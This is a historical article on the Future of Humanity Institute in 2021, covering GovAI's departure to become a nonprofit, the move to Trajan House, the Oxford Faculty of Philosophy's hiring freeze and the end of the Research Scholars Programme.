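# The Future of Humanity Institute in 2021: GovAI's independence, the move to Trajan House and the dispute with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy

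## What FHI was and how it stood at the end of 2020

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the Faculty of Philosophy at Oxford University. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it in 2005 and directed it until the University closed it in April 2024. Its researchers studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially existential risks, meaning events that could drive humanity extinct or permanently destroy its potential. Artificial intelligence became their best-known subject, but they also worked on engineered pandemics, human enhancement, the ethics of future populations and the likelihood of intelligent life beyond Earth.

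In 2021 FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left to become an independent nonprofit. The institute also settled into Trajan House, an office building it shared with like-minded organisations, and the head of its programme for young researchers resigned. These changes happened during a hiring freeze that the Faculty of Philosophy had begun in 2020. The Faculty was able to impose the freeze because, since FHI's founding, it had administered the institute's money, most of which FHI raised outside the University.

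### From three researchers to about forty staff

FHI began as a three-year project. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, at the time the largest gift in the University's history. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who work on catastrophic risks, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) writes that a small part of the gift funded FHI, enough for "a few people for three years". One of them was Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who arrived in January 2006 and stayed until FHI closed. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the first years.

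Because money was tight, researchers took on less relevant topics that brought in funding. They also felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as philosophy or science. Their first major project, with European Union funding, dealt with the ethics of improving human cognition. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the group published 40 journal papers. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković also edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that helped to turn separate concerns about asteroids, nuclear war and new technologies into a field of study.

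FHI turned to AI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. It became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines that far exceed human intelligence. FHI had meanwhile hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. After the book's success, funders offered much more money, and the institute expanded into teams with wide autonomy, including one on biological risks. The political scientist Allan Dafoe came in 2017 to set up the AI governance programme that later became GovAI. In 2018 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute, and FHI began to fund doctoral students from across the University.

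Just before the pandemic FHI had around 40 staff, by Sandberg's count, plus a changing group of interns, summer fellows and academic visitors. Its staff had grown roughly tenfold in fifteen years, with most of the growth in the last five. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the Faculty that housed it, but he gives no headcount for either. The comparison is hard to check because it depends on whether one counts college tutors, doctoral students and visitors.

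FHI did not want to keep everything it started, even as it grew, so a team's departure was not in itself a sign of trouble. Sandberg describes a habit of picking up a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, and then "setting it free" once others had taken an interest. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became founding executive director of a sister centre on existential risk at Cambridge, which opened in 2012. FHI later handed its research on risk models in the insurance industry to another Oxford institute.

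### A research group without a legal existence of its own

FHI had its own name, director, website and funders, but legally it was part of a department of the University of Oxford. The University is a single corporation, the Chancellor, Masters and Scholars, a status it traces back to the thirteenth century. When the University explained FHI's closure in 2024, it called FHI "a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy", in a statement quoted in the online discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. In the farewell notice on its website, FHI used a softer phrase, calling the Faculty its "organizational home".

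This meant that FHI's researchers were University employees on University pay scales. Bostrom could choose candidates, but he could not appoint them alone. Faculty staff assessed Sandberg at his interview in 2005, and appointment panels continued to include academics from outside the institute, who had to find a candidate's work comprehensible. According to Sandberg, it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for someone whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. This seriously limited FHI, which wanted computer scientists, biologists and political scientists.

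FHI's employment policy made it more dependent on the Faculty's cooperation. Because the University rarely dismisses anyone, Bostrom hired people on contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them. This let FHI take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant that most of the staff were always within a few years of leaving, and the institute had to keep hiring to stay the same size. A block on new appointments would shrink it quickly, even if it had plenty of money.

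The University also controlled money that came from outside funders. When Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, decided to support Dafoe's research at FHI, it recommended a gift of £323,646 to the University of Oxford, the only body that could legally receive it. University rules then applied. An older version of the University of Oxford's *Financial Regulations* binds all employees except those of the University Press, whether general funds, research grants or trust money pay for their posts. According to the preamble to the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 1 of 2010*, the University's governing Council makes these rules under its statutory responsibility for University finances. The rules also determine who may sign contracts or commit expenditure. Even when the funder and the University had both approved a grant to FHI, it had to pass into an account within the Faculty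 before anyone at the institute could use it.

Outside help could ease this. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an American charity that offers administrative and logistical help to researchers on existential risk. In a 2017 grant proposal, it listed FHI among the groups it expected to support. Such a charity can buy services or help with events, but it cannot create a post at Oxford.

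### The grants that changed its scale

FHI's funding was modest in its first decade. The Oxford Martin School, the interdisciplinary body that Martin's gift created, provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million for a programme on future technology from 2012 to 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for the research on risk models. Including private donations, Sandberg's figures for the years to 2016 add up to a little over £4 million, about 60 per cent of it from the Martin School. That total excludes two awards from the mid-2010s: €2 million from the European Research Council, and $1.8 million for FHI researchers from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from technology.

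Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, then became the largest funder. Its first major grant, in March 2017, was £1,620,452 for general support. FHI then received about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that came irregularly, and spent about the same. The institute planned to put £1 million of the new money into its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff. With a year's costs in reserve, it could offer someone a job without waiting for a grant decision.

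The funder had doubts as well. In *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), which explained the award, Open Philanthropy praised Bostrom as an unusually original thinker but observed that junior researchers got little attention from a senior figure. It also thought that Bostrom personally produced a large share of FHI's most valuable output, so extra money might buy proportionally less. It added that Bostrom had deliberately chosen to spend little time on guidance, and that this was not necessarily unreasonable. Open Philanthropy was sympathetic to FHI and wrote well before the quarrels of 2021, so its remarks are good evidence that outsiders could see FHI's thin management while the institute was still small.

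The second grant was much larger. In October 2018 the Oxford Martin School announced a donation of up to £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures, the largest in the Faculty's history. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million at the start and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. The University of Oxford described the further funds in its own notice as "contingent on hiring". The largest portions were for the Research Scholars Programme, whose costs the donation would cover until 2021, and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Up to eight graduate students would receive full funding.

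Sandberg writes that a large part of this money remained unspent, and he blames first the Faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and then its hiring freezes. He gives no amount. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists a ceiling of £13,428,434 over three years and, after a last revision in January 2021, a committed total of $12,250,810. That is around 70 per cent of the ceiling at the exchange rates of the time. FHI may not have spent everything that was committed, so the record is compatible with Sandberg's account. The grant depended unusually heavily on the Faculty's decisions because the donors had tied the later money to new staff, whom only the University could appoint.

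Nothing suggests that FHI or its main funder, Open Philanthropy, expected the growth to stop. In February 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $939,263 for new doctoral positions.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

The intellectual background to Open Philanthropy's interest in FHI was effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of FHI's early researchers, helped to start the movement. In 2009 he and William MacAskill, then a graduate student, founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members give away a tenth of their income. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford nonprofit that supports the movement, later ran a joint project with FHI on how governments should set priorities and handle new technological risks.

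Ord's first concern was poverty, and his early research compared the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries. Over the following decade he and much of the effective altruism movement came to accept longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They drew on Bostrom's 2003 argument that the future could contain so many worthwhile lives that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be enormously valuable. Ord, who belonged to both FHI and the movement, presented the case for longtermism to a general audience in his book *The Precipice* (2020). By then effective altruists were putting large amounts of money and talent into the problems that FHI had worked on since its early years.

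### Littlegate House and the pandemic

For most of its history FHI occupied part of Littlegate House, an office building with few windows on St Ebbe's Street in central Oxford. At first it shared the premises with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Around 2011 FHI moved downstairs to a larger set of rooms. The James Martin Room, in the middle, had whiteboards on nearly every side, and people left their diagrams up for days or weeks so that others could add to them. Two meeting rooms were named after Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who each helped to avert a nuclear war.

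FHI's staff had outgrown its offices. Sandberg reproduces a floorplan from October 2019, labelled "the point of maximal density", with visitors working in the main meeting rooms because the desks had run out. Research meetings were standing room only. At lunch, more than a dozen people would squeeze into a kitchen with space for about six and eat vegan food from a nearby supermarket. Sandberg remembers this with affection, and often failed to reach his own office in the morning because someone had stopped him to talk about an idea. Still, it would have been reasonable to want a new building in 2019, regardless of relations with the Faculty.

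Early in 2020 FHI's biosecurity researchers noticed the outbreak in Wuhan and warned their colleagues to prepare to work from home. The launch party for *The Precipice* took place on 6 March, two weeks before lockdown. After that the staff worked apart, and few of them guessed for how long. One group set up a pandemic forecasting project that advised officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Crowded conversations at Littlegate House had been a large part of how FHI worked, but the staff did not share an office again until they moved to Trajan House. At the end of 2020 FHI was a big research group with no working office life, much of its largest grant still unused, and no freedom to recruit.

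### The surviving evidence

Some of the evidence about 2021 dates from the time. Announcements show when something happened and what the people involved chose to say publicly, but they may leave out disagreements. Grant records are more exact, but they show only what a funder committed, and FHI staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's pages on the 2017 and 2018 awards before publication. Property records can show how a building was used, but not why a tenant chose it. FHI's research papers show what its members were working on, though papers usually appear some time after they are written.

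Evidence about motives comes mostly from people's memories. Sandberg finished his report in the institute's last days, and Oxford's research archive received it on 12 April 2024, four days before the closure. The entry for Future of Humanity Institute (2024) describes it as "an oral history and research summary", and Sandberg warns at the start that it "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Ough interviewed Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and other former staff after the closure. He published his findings first in a magazine article, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and then in his book. In the article, he discloses that the magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy.

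Almost no testimony is available from the Faculty. Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the University answered a detailed list of questions with the statement it had already issued about the closure. Nearly all the testimony about why the two bodies fell out therefore comes from former FHI staff. Because they were looking back on an institute they had lost, their criticisms of it deserve particular weight. Sandberg, for example, concedes that FHI put too little effort into its relations with the Faculty.

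FHI's website is a limited source because the institute lost the ability to update it in 2022. A mission statement from 2020 remained the last public version. The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry notes that little is left at the old address, although the Internet Archive holds copies of earlier pages. Those copies preserve what FHI posted during 2021, but staff could not add a fuller account once the year's consequences had become clear.

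## GovAI's departure and the new building: announcements and records

GovAI began in 2016 as the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which Allan Dafoe founded at Yale University. It was one of the first groups to study what progress in AI would mean for public policy. Dafoe started a programme at Oxford in 2017, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018. Ben Garfinkel, who led GovAI after it left Oxford, had been in the Yale group from the start. By 2021 most of GovAI's members worked outside Oxford, at other universities, companies and think tanks.

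### The DeepMind offer

GovAI announced its departure on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry dates its independence to June 2021. According to the announcement, GovAI left because DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had offered Dafoe a senior role. The University told GovAI that Dafoe could not hold posts at both DeepMind and Oxford, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his holding both. If he took the job, GovAI would therefore lose that status, so the group "opted to become an independent nonprofit".

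GovAI's leaders had already considered setting up a nonprofit to support people who worked on AI governance from a longtermist point of view. They expected a nonprofit to involve much less administration and give them more freedom to try new activities. Independence also suited GovAI because its membership had spread well beyond Oxford.

GovAI did not explain why the University ruled out a dual appointment, or why another academic could not have taken over the centre. One obstacle was probably that Dafoe was a political scientist, and FHI struggled to obtain senior posts for people from outside philosophy. A successor from outside the team would also have needed a new appointment during the hiring freeze. Promoting someone from within might have been easier, but there is no sign that anyone proposed it.

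Sandberg explains the departure differently in his 2024 account, where he says GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the Faculty's administration had imposed. He does not mention the DeepMind offer in that passage.

The two explanations are partly compatible. In both, GovAI left in 2021 because of rules made in Oxford, and administration was a burden. They could refer to the same decision, since a ban on holding two posts is a bureaucratic restriction. But GovAI blamed a specific obstacle, which it attributed to "the university" without mentioning the Faculty or the freeze, whereas Sandberg blames the Faculty's restrictions in general.

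GovAI's annual report for 2021 gives Sandberg some support. GovAI described greater flexibility as a particularly significant result of leaving Oxford, and the first two areas it listed were hiring and fundraising, which the Faculty had frozen at FHI. Still, GovAI noticed this benefit after leaving, so it is weaker evidence than a motive stated beforehand would be.

Both sides also had reasons to give an incomplete account. When GovAI made its announcement, five people from FHI, including Garfinkel and Toby Ord, were waiting for the University's approval to take part in the new organisation, so it would have been a bad time to complain about the Faculty. Sandberg was writing as FHI closed, and he believed that Faculty bureaucracy had gradually suffocated it.

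The DeepMind offer better explains the timing, because GovAI reported it at the time and Dafoe took the job. Frustration with administration probably explains why the group chose independence so readily. Neither account proves that GovAI would have stayed if DeepMind had made no offer, or that anyone in the Faculty wanted it to go.

### Relaunch under a fiscal sponsor

The separation took several months. Staff members Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux did much of the work. During 2021 GovAI completed its exit from the University, reorganised its management, built a new website and raised $3.8 million for the coming years.

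GovAI then announced on the Forum that it had relaunched as a nonprofit. It must have made the announcement between late 2021 and spring 2022, because its new website was already online and it was taking applications for its next summer fellowship. GovAI therefore left Oxford in 2021, but the public relaunch may have come in early 2022.

By then the leadership plan had changed. GovAI had first said that Dafoe would continue as co-leader, but Garfinkel took charge as acting director. Dafoe, who now ran DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team, became president, advising GovAI and collaborating on research. Garfinkel remained a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI Governance Team, so he led both GovAI and the team that FHI kept on the same subject.

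The core team had eight other members, including the economist Anton Korinek. The five members of the advisory board were Dafoe, Ord, the Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (an American research centre), and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

GovAI planned to continue its research, seminars and twice-yearly fellowships for junior researchers. It also planned an annual conference and student prizes, and was considering making grants. It would experiment for about two years and drop whatever did not seem to have enough effect. FHI would have found such plans hard to carry out because it could not recruit or raise money freely.

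Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, according to the Forum's entry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which passed on money from the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, had given more than $600,000. Effective Altruism Funds, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave smaller sums, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also contributed.

GovAI was not yet a legal entity. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave it temporary fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity holds a project's money and takes legal responsibility for it until the project can register on its own. The charity behind the Centre later renamed itself Effective Ventures. In its conflict-of-interest policy from the sponsorship period, GovAI acknowledged that Effective Ventures' trustees had authority over it. Its own advisory board could only make recommendations, though GovAI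 promised to follow them.

Legally, GovAI had swapped one host for another. Unlike its previous host, Effective Ventures let GovAI run itself and recruit, and both parties intended the arrangement to be temporary.

GovAI separated from Effective Ventures in 2024 and set up an American charity with a British subsidiary, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). GovAI now writes on its website that it left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the American tax category for charities. That was the aim in 2021, but GovAI had no such charity of its own until 2024.

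### A DeepMind employee and research on AI companies

In a comment on the first announcement, a user named ofer objected to the plan for Dafoe to help lead GovAI. Ofer pointed to GovAI's research agenda, which asked when governments should intervene in AI companies and what legal tools they could use to control them. Such regulation could affect Alphabet's share price. Ofer argued that if a DeepMind employee were a co-leader, GovAI would have a severe conflict of interest in anything it did, or avoided doing, about regulation.

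Ofer first wrote that Alphabet had a legal obligation to maximise its share price, then retracted the claim in January 2022, calling it "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong". The main argument does not depend on that claim, because a conflict of interest exists if Dafoe's employer could gain or lose from the policies GovAI studied.

GovAI's representative agreed that such conflicts needed managing and admitted that the organisation had not yet decided how. The representative said that GovAI would keep working on regulation, and that most of its policy research so far had been cautious and had seldom judged whether there should be more regulation or less. GovAI wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. Anyone with a clear conflict would withdraw from that decision, for instance if GovAI were to publish a ranking of how responsibly AI companies behaved. The representative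 added that most collaborators would have other employers and that GovAI would not manage them closely.

Withdrawing from a decision works well enough for a ranking, where everyone can see that a decision is being made. It does much less about the questions that researchers never take up, which were half of ofer's worry. Collaborators with other employers reduce the influence of any one person at GovAI, but some of those employers could also be AI companies.

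The written policy that followed went further, giving Garfinkel the final say on most matters and describing Dafoe's dual role as needing careful attention. GovAI would ask anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of a decision. People with a strong conflict should also avoid giving opinions that might bias it. Yet Dafoe still chaired the advisory board, which was due to become GovAI's governing board once the sponsorship ended.

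After the relaunch, GovAI said that it did not currently accept funding from private companies. Ofer asked whether "private" covered companies listed on a stock exchange and recommended a lasting ban, arguing that the possibility of future funding could influence researchers. GovAI later changed the wording to "for-profit organisations", which made clear that listed companies were included, but it still said only that it did "not currently" take such donations.

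A smaller dispute concerned the annual report for 2021. When ofer asked about an unfamiliar donor, GovAI removed the name and explained that the donor preferred to be anonymous. It said the donor was a nonprofit funded from outside the AI industry. That would be reassuring, but outsiders cannot check it.

The original objection became much weaker as Dafoe's role shrank. Dafoe went from co-leader to president, though nothing shows that the criticism caused this. Dafoe and Cotra both left the board in 2024, when it gained formal powers. GovAI's *Team* page now lists Dafoe as an affiliate, along with three other affiliates who work at Google DeepMind. GovAI also advises AI companies on their safety policies, and some of its former fellows work for them. GovAI's connection with the industry is now looser and spread over more people, so a rule about individual decisions is less useful.

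### Growth outside the University

GovAI had 25 people in May 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), and 40 full-time staff by the end of 2025. Its spending almost doubled in 2025, to $11.9 million. About 80 people took part in its three-month fellowships that year, from 18,000 applications, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its researchers studied how AI companies should manage risks, whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic, and how AI might affect jobs. In November 2026 GovAI's website listed 60 staff and scholars, more than FHI had employed at its peak.

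Several people now involved with GovAI have FHI connections. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, sits on GovAI's board, and GovAI's chief of staff, Georg Arndt, used to be a project manager at FHI.

Independence explains only part of this growth. Governments became much more interested in AI in 2023, and applications to GovAI's fellowships rose from 670 that year to 9,700 in 2024. GovAI might have benefited from the same interest had it stayed inside Oxford, but it could hardly have tripled its staff under a hiring freeze. This makes Sandberg's complaint about Faculty restrictions look more reasonable.

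GovAI left the University in 2021 but barely moved, because its first office as a nonprofit was in the same building as FHI. It moved its British office to London in April 2025.

### Who paid for Trajan House

That building was Trajan House, on Mill Street. Ough puts it on the outskirts of Oxford, while the Centre for Effective Altruism, which now runs it, advertises an office in the city centre. According to *Trajan House*, a notice from the University of Oxford's estates office, the University leased about half of the building and the Centre leased the rest. The University's half was for FHI and the Global Priorities Institute, another research unit in the Faculty. Both had been in Littlegate House. The estates office expected the move to give them "the extra space needed to expand their activities" and a chance to collaborate more closely.

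This lease counts against the theory that Oxford as a whole had decided to squeeze FHI out by 2020. The University was renting rooms for FHI, and its estates office was planning for the institute to grow, at about the time the Faculty stopped it from hiring. The two decisions may have come from people who had little to do with each other, and negotiations for the lease could have started before the hiring freeze.

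In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, together worth $776,271, to the University and the Centre for Effective Altruism to help pay for the office. The Centre would share the space with FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and the Forethought Foundation, which also belonged to the effective altruism movement. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments of the proposal.

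A much larger grant followed in 2022, when Open Philanthropy recommended £1.5 million (about $1.84 million) for FHI's office space, which several other groups doing longtermist research shared. The sum was close to Open Philanthropy's first major grant to FHI, but this time the money went to Effective Ventures rather than the University. Open Philanthropy did not publish a reason. The arrangement would have avoided putting a grant through the Faculty, which had frozen FHI's fundraising, but it may also just have been the simplest way to pay the organisation that operated the building.

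### The date of the move

The estates office wrote that FHI and the Global Priorities Institute would move in "by the end of November", once refurbishment was complete, but did not give the year. Sandberg says FHI moved to Trajan House in 2021, during the pandemic. The Centre for Effective Altruism says Effective Ventures began operating the office in 2021.

If the estates office meant November 2020, which would fit the date of the first grants, the move ran late. If it meant November 2021, FHI arrived at the very end of the year. Either way, 2021 is the best date for the move, but the month is uncertain.

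A precise date for the move is less meaningful because of the pandemic, since an institute can change its address while its staff are at home. According to Ough, the staff reunited at Trajan House after the worst of the pandemic. Unopened cardboard boxes stood in FHI's new rooms for months.

### Sharing a building

At Trajan House, University employees and charity employees worked side by side under different rules. The building had a nap room, but FHI's staff could not use it because they were University employees. Ough puts this down to "bureaucratic reasons" and does not elaborate. Presumably a researcher who moved from FHI's payroll to GovAI's could have used the room.

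The fridge contained Huel, a powdered meal replacement. People who stopped for lunch could meet staff from the other organisations. The Centre now describes a large cafeteria with a daily lunch for everyone in the building, private offices, and shared offices for three to seven people. Visitors can also have desks. By this description, the building was a clear improvement on Littlegate House.

FHI's researchers did not necessarily find Trajan House better than their old premises. It had nothing like the James Martin Room, and Ough reports that its offices were not much more spacious than the old ones. Senior staff came in less often. Bostrom noticed that the building overlooked a graveyard and named it "Corpsewatch Manor". The building's effect is hard to separate from those of the pandemic, which had changed people's working habits, and the freeze, which left fewer and fewer colleagues to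 talk to.

Ough suggests that moving into what was effectively the headquarters of effective altruism made intellectual sense but may not have helped FHI's relations with Oxford. A former employee of the Centre told him that the University had rarely shown much interest in the movement. Anyone at Oxford who did hold the location against FHI would have been overlooking the University's own part in it, since the University's maintenance pages list the building under the Faculty of Philosophy, with the Centre for Effective Altruism as one of the occupants.

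The Centre took over running Trajan House from Effective Ventures in August 2025. In 2026 the main users are the Centre and Forethought, a research organisation. People from Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and the careers charity 80,000 Hours also work there. FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and GovAI are no longer there.

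## Why FHI and the Faculty fell out: recollections and the end of the Research Scholars Programme

While GovAI made plans to recruit elsewhere, the rest of FHI stayed at Oxford under the hiring freeze. Sandberg writes that the Faculty began to block hiring and fundraising in 2020. Ough dates the block on hiring to late 2020 and attributes it to the University. In the farewell notice that Toby Ord posted on its website, FHI blamed the Faculty in almost the same words as Sandberg, so the notice is hardly independent support for his account.

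The two versions are easy to reconcile, because the Faculty is part of the University and may have needed its approval. Sandberg worked under the restrictions and is probably right about where they came from. The decision does not seem to be public, so its exact date, scope and official reason are unknown.

According to Ough, the freeze thawed "every now and then on a negotiated basis", but he does not describe the negotiations or what FHI had to concede. Some people also started work in 2021 because they already had offers, so an arrival that year does not prove that the Faculty had relented. One researcher, for example, received an offer in late 2020 and arrived the following October.

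Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle FHI's work. Their accounts are good evidence of how staff experienced the freeze, but much weaker evidence of what the Faculty intended, which staff mostly had to guess.

### The Research Scholars Programme

The freeze particularly damaged the Research Scholars Programme, which could not survive without new intakes. Owen Cotton-Barratt had designed it for people with many ideas who did not know which to pursue. In Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021), he argued that academic careers funnel researchers into established fields, where grants, supervisors and appreciative colleagues already exist. An important question that nobody studies has none of these, so young researchers avoid it. His remedy was to pay them for two years while they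 worked out what was worth doing.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme*, a page for applicants, scholars kept most of their time for their own projects. They could also join supervised six-week projects, and in their second year they took on a larger project lasting three to six months. An adviser met each scholar every fortnight, and a board the scholar had chosen reviewed the work every quarter. Scholars got closer attention than Open Philanthropy had seen junior researchers get at FHI in 2017, though some scholars still wanted more guidance.

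The programme was informal in spirit, but its posts were ordinary University jobs. The Future of Humanity Institute's advertisement for one of them, *Senior Research Scholar*, offered a 24-month contract in the Faculty of Philosophy at £32,236 to £36,609 a year. The Faculty's administrators therefore had to process a batch of appointments for each new cohort, many of them for people who were not philosophers.

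FHI took 19 scholars in its first two intakes, from about 400 applicants. Ten left in autumn 2020, and eight of them let FHI publish their plans in *Next steps for departing research scholars*. Three had jobs at FHI. Cassidy Nelson was acting co-lead of the biotechnology team, Chris van Merwijk joined the AI safety team and Max Daniel became the programme's project manager. Ondrej Bajgar had an offer of a doctoral place at Oxford and an affiliation with FHI. Carina Prunkl, who had written a doctorate on the philosophy of physics, moved to the University's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 to run his own research organisation. Of the remaining two, one went to an American research centre and the other to a master's course in London.

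These destinations show that the programme supplied FHI with staff, but not how well it worked, because they are early and FHI chose to publicise them. When the freeze stopped the intake of scholars, FHI also lost potential staff whom it would have had two years to assess before giving them a longer-term role.

### The last cohort

In late summer 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) advertised about eight more places, with a deadline of 14 September and a likely start in spring 2021. FHI called this the second cohort, although it was the third. It planned interviews for early October, so it had probably chosen most of the scholars before the freeze took effect. On 24 March 2021 Times Higher Education reported that the scholars would start in April.

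No further cohort followed. A former employee recalled that the programme tried to recruit again in January 2021 but could not. Publicly, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) told prospective applicants that it expected to reopen applications during 2021, but that the timetable was uncertain, partly because of the pandemic. In *Summer Research Fellowship*, it announced without explanation that its six-week scheme for new researchers would not open that year either. Nothing on FHI's website in 2021 suggested a dispute with the Faculty.

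FHI does not seem to have announced the end of the programme. If the third cohort served full two-year contracts, the last scholars left around spring 2023. Some may have left sooner, since the programme let people leave early for other opportunities. By then FHI could no longer update its website, which would help explain the lack of an announcement.

Funding was available throughout. According to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,586,224 in May 2020 to hire future scholars. It then recommended $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, to be paid through the University. The award's title in Open Philanthropy's grants list gives the year as 2021, and the month was apparently April, when the third cohort began.

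The later grant does not fit easily with the fundraising freeze. FHI may have negotiated an exception or applied before the freeze began, or the University may never have accepted the full amount. In any case, FHI's main funder was still willing to pay for new scholars several months after the hiring freeze began. The awards totalled about $4.7 million, but FHI brought in only one more cohort.

### Cotton-Barratt's resignation

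Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. He addressed his letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of the institute's allies. He later showed it to Ough, who found the tone gentle and the substance serious.

In the letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the University. Another employee later described a resignation letter from the same month, almost certainly this one, in which a senior colleague blamed FHI's bad relationship with the Faculty for its inability to hire or raise money.

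The letter eventually reached the Faculty, to the dismay of FHI's staff. Ough says that Cotton-Barratt was not responsible, but does not identify who was. In 2024 Cotton-Barratt told Ough that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI" and that he had written the letter in the hope of helping the institute improve. Bostrom thought the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He attributed it to effective altruism's culture of extreme openness, and reckoned it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

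The letter cannot have caused the hiring freeze, which had begun more than half a year earlier. It could have prolonged the freeze by giving the Faculty a senior insider's account of poor management. Bostrom's estimate of a year's delay implies he thought relations could have improved without the letter, but nobody from the Faculty has confirmed this.

The letter is more useful than most of the later interviews for working out what went wrong. Cotton-Barratt wrote it during the dispute, more than two years before FHI closed, and he was criticising an institute he wanted to save. He was also well placed to judge because he had run the programme that the freeze hit hardest.

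### Slow administration

FHI's staff complained most about how long University procedures took. One of them invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Carrick Flynn, a former FHI administrator, explained in the online discussion of Sandberg's report that 308 was the number of emails he had needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after the University had already accepted it.

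In another case, FHI was unable to expand its Covid-19 forecasting project. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led the project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned governments about a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, the University found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because the project would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

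Bostrom blamed cultural differences. He said the Faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing that person 40 years later. FHI changed its research topics often and wanted to hire quickly, hold conferences and work with companies. Its staff also had a philosophical reason to be impatient, because Bostrom's argument about the value of the future implied that any delay in reaching it would be an enormous loss.

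Slow administration can explain unspent grants and exhausted staff. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles, sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. Slow administration explains the freeze less well, because a freeze is a decision to stop applications rather than a delay in handling them. The Faculty might have imposed the freeze because it was overwhelmed; by Sandberg's account, it already struggled to process appointments. But stopping FHI from raising money would have been an odd way to relieve the pressure, since new grants could have paid for more administrators.

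Open Philanthropy tried to help with this. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* lists a $400,000 grant for the institute's administration in November 2021, paid through Effective Ventures, the charity that was also temporarily hosting GovAI. Outside money could pay for some help, but the Faculty still had to approve every University post.

### FHI's own conduct

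Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former administrator, wrote in the discussion of Sandberg's report that the breakdown between FHI and Oxford "was not one-sided", at least in his time. He had dealt with the Faculty for four years and thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the largest single cause of FHI's end. He also disliked FHI's habit of praising administrators for working extreme hours instead of fixing the problems that made those hours necessary.

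Flynn saw the same hours as heroic, although he warned others not to repeat them. He wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Both men had done the administrative work themselves, so they did not disagree simply because one was better informed. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's day-to-day experience came from an earlier period. He could describe habits that annoyed the Faculty from early on, but he had left FHI by the time the freeze began.

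Some of the offences Ough records were trivial. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without completing risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Years of such incidents could have persuaded administrators that FHI would ignore any rule it found inconvenient, and made them unwilling to trust it with exceptions, though any one of them seems too minor to explain freezing a large research institute.

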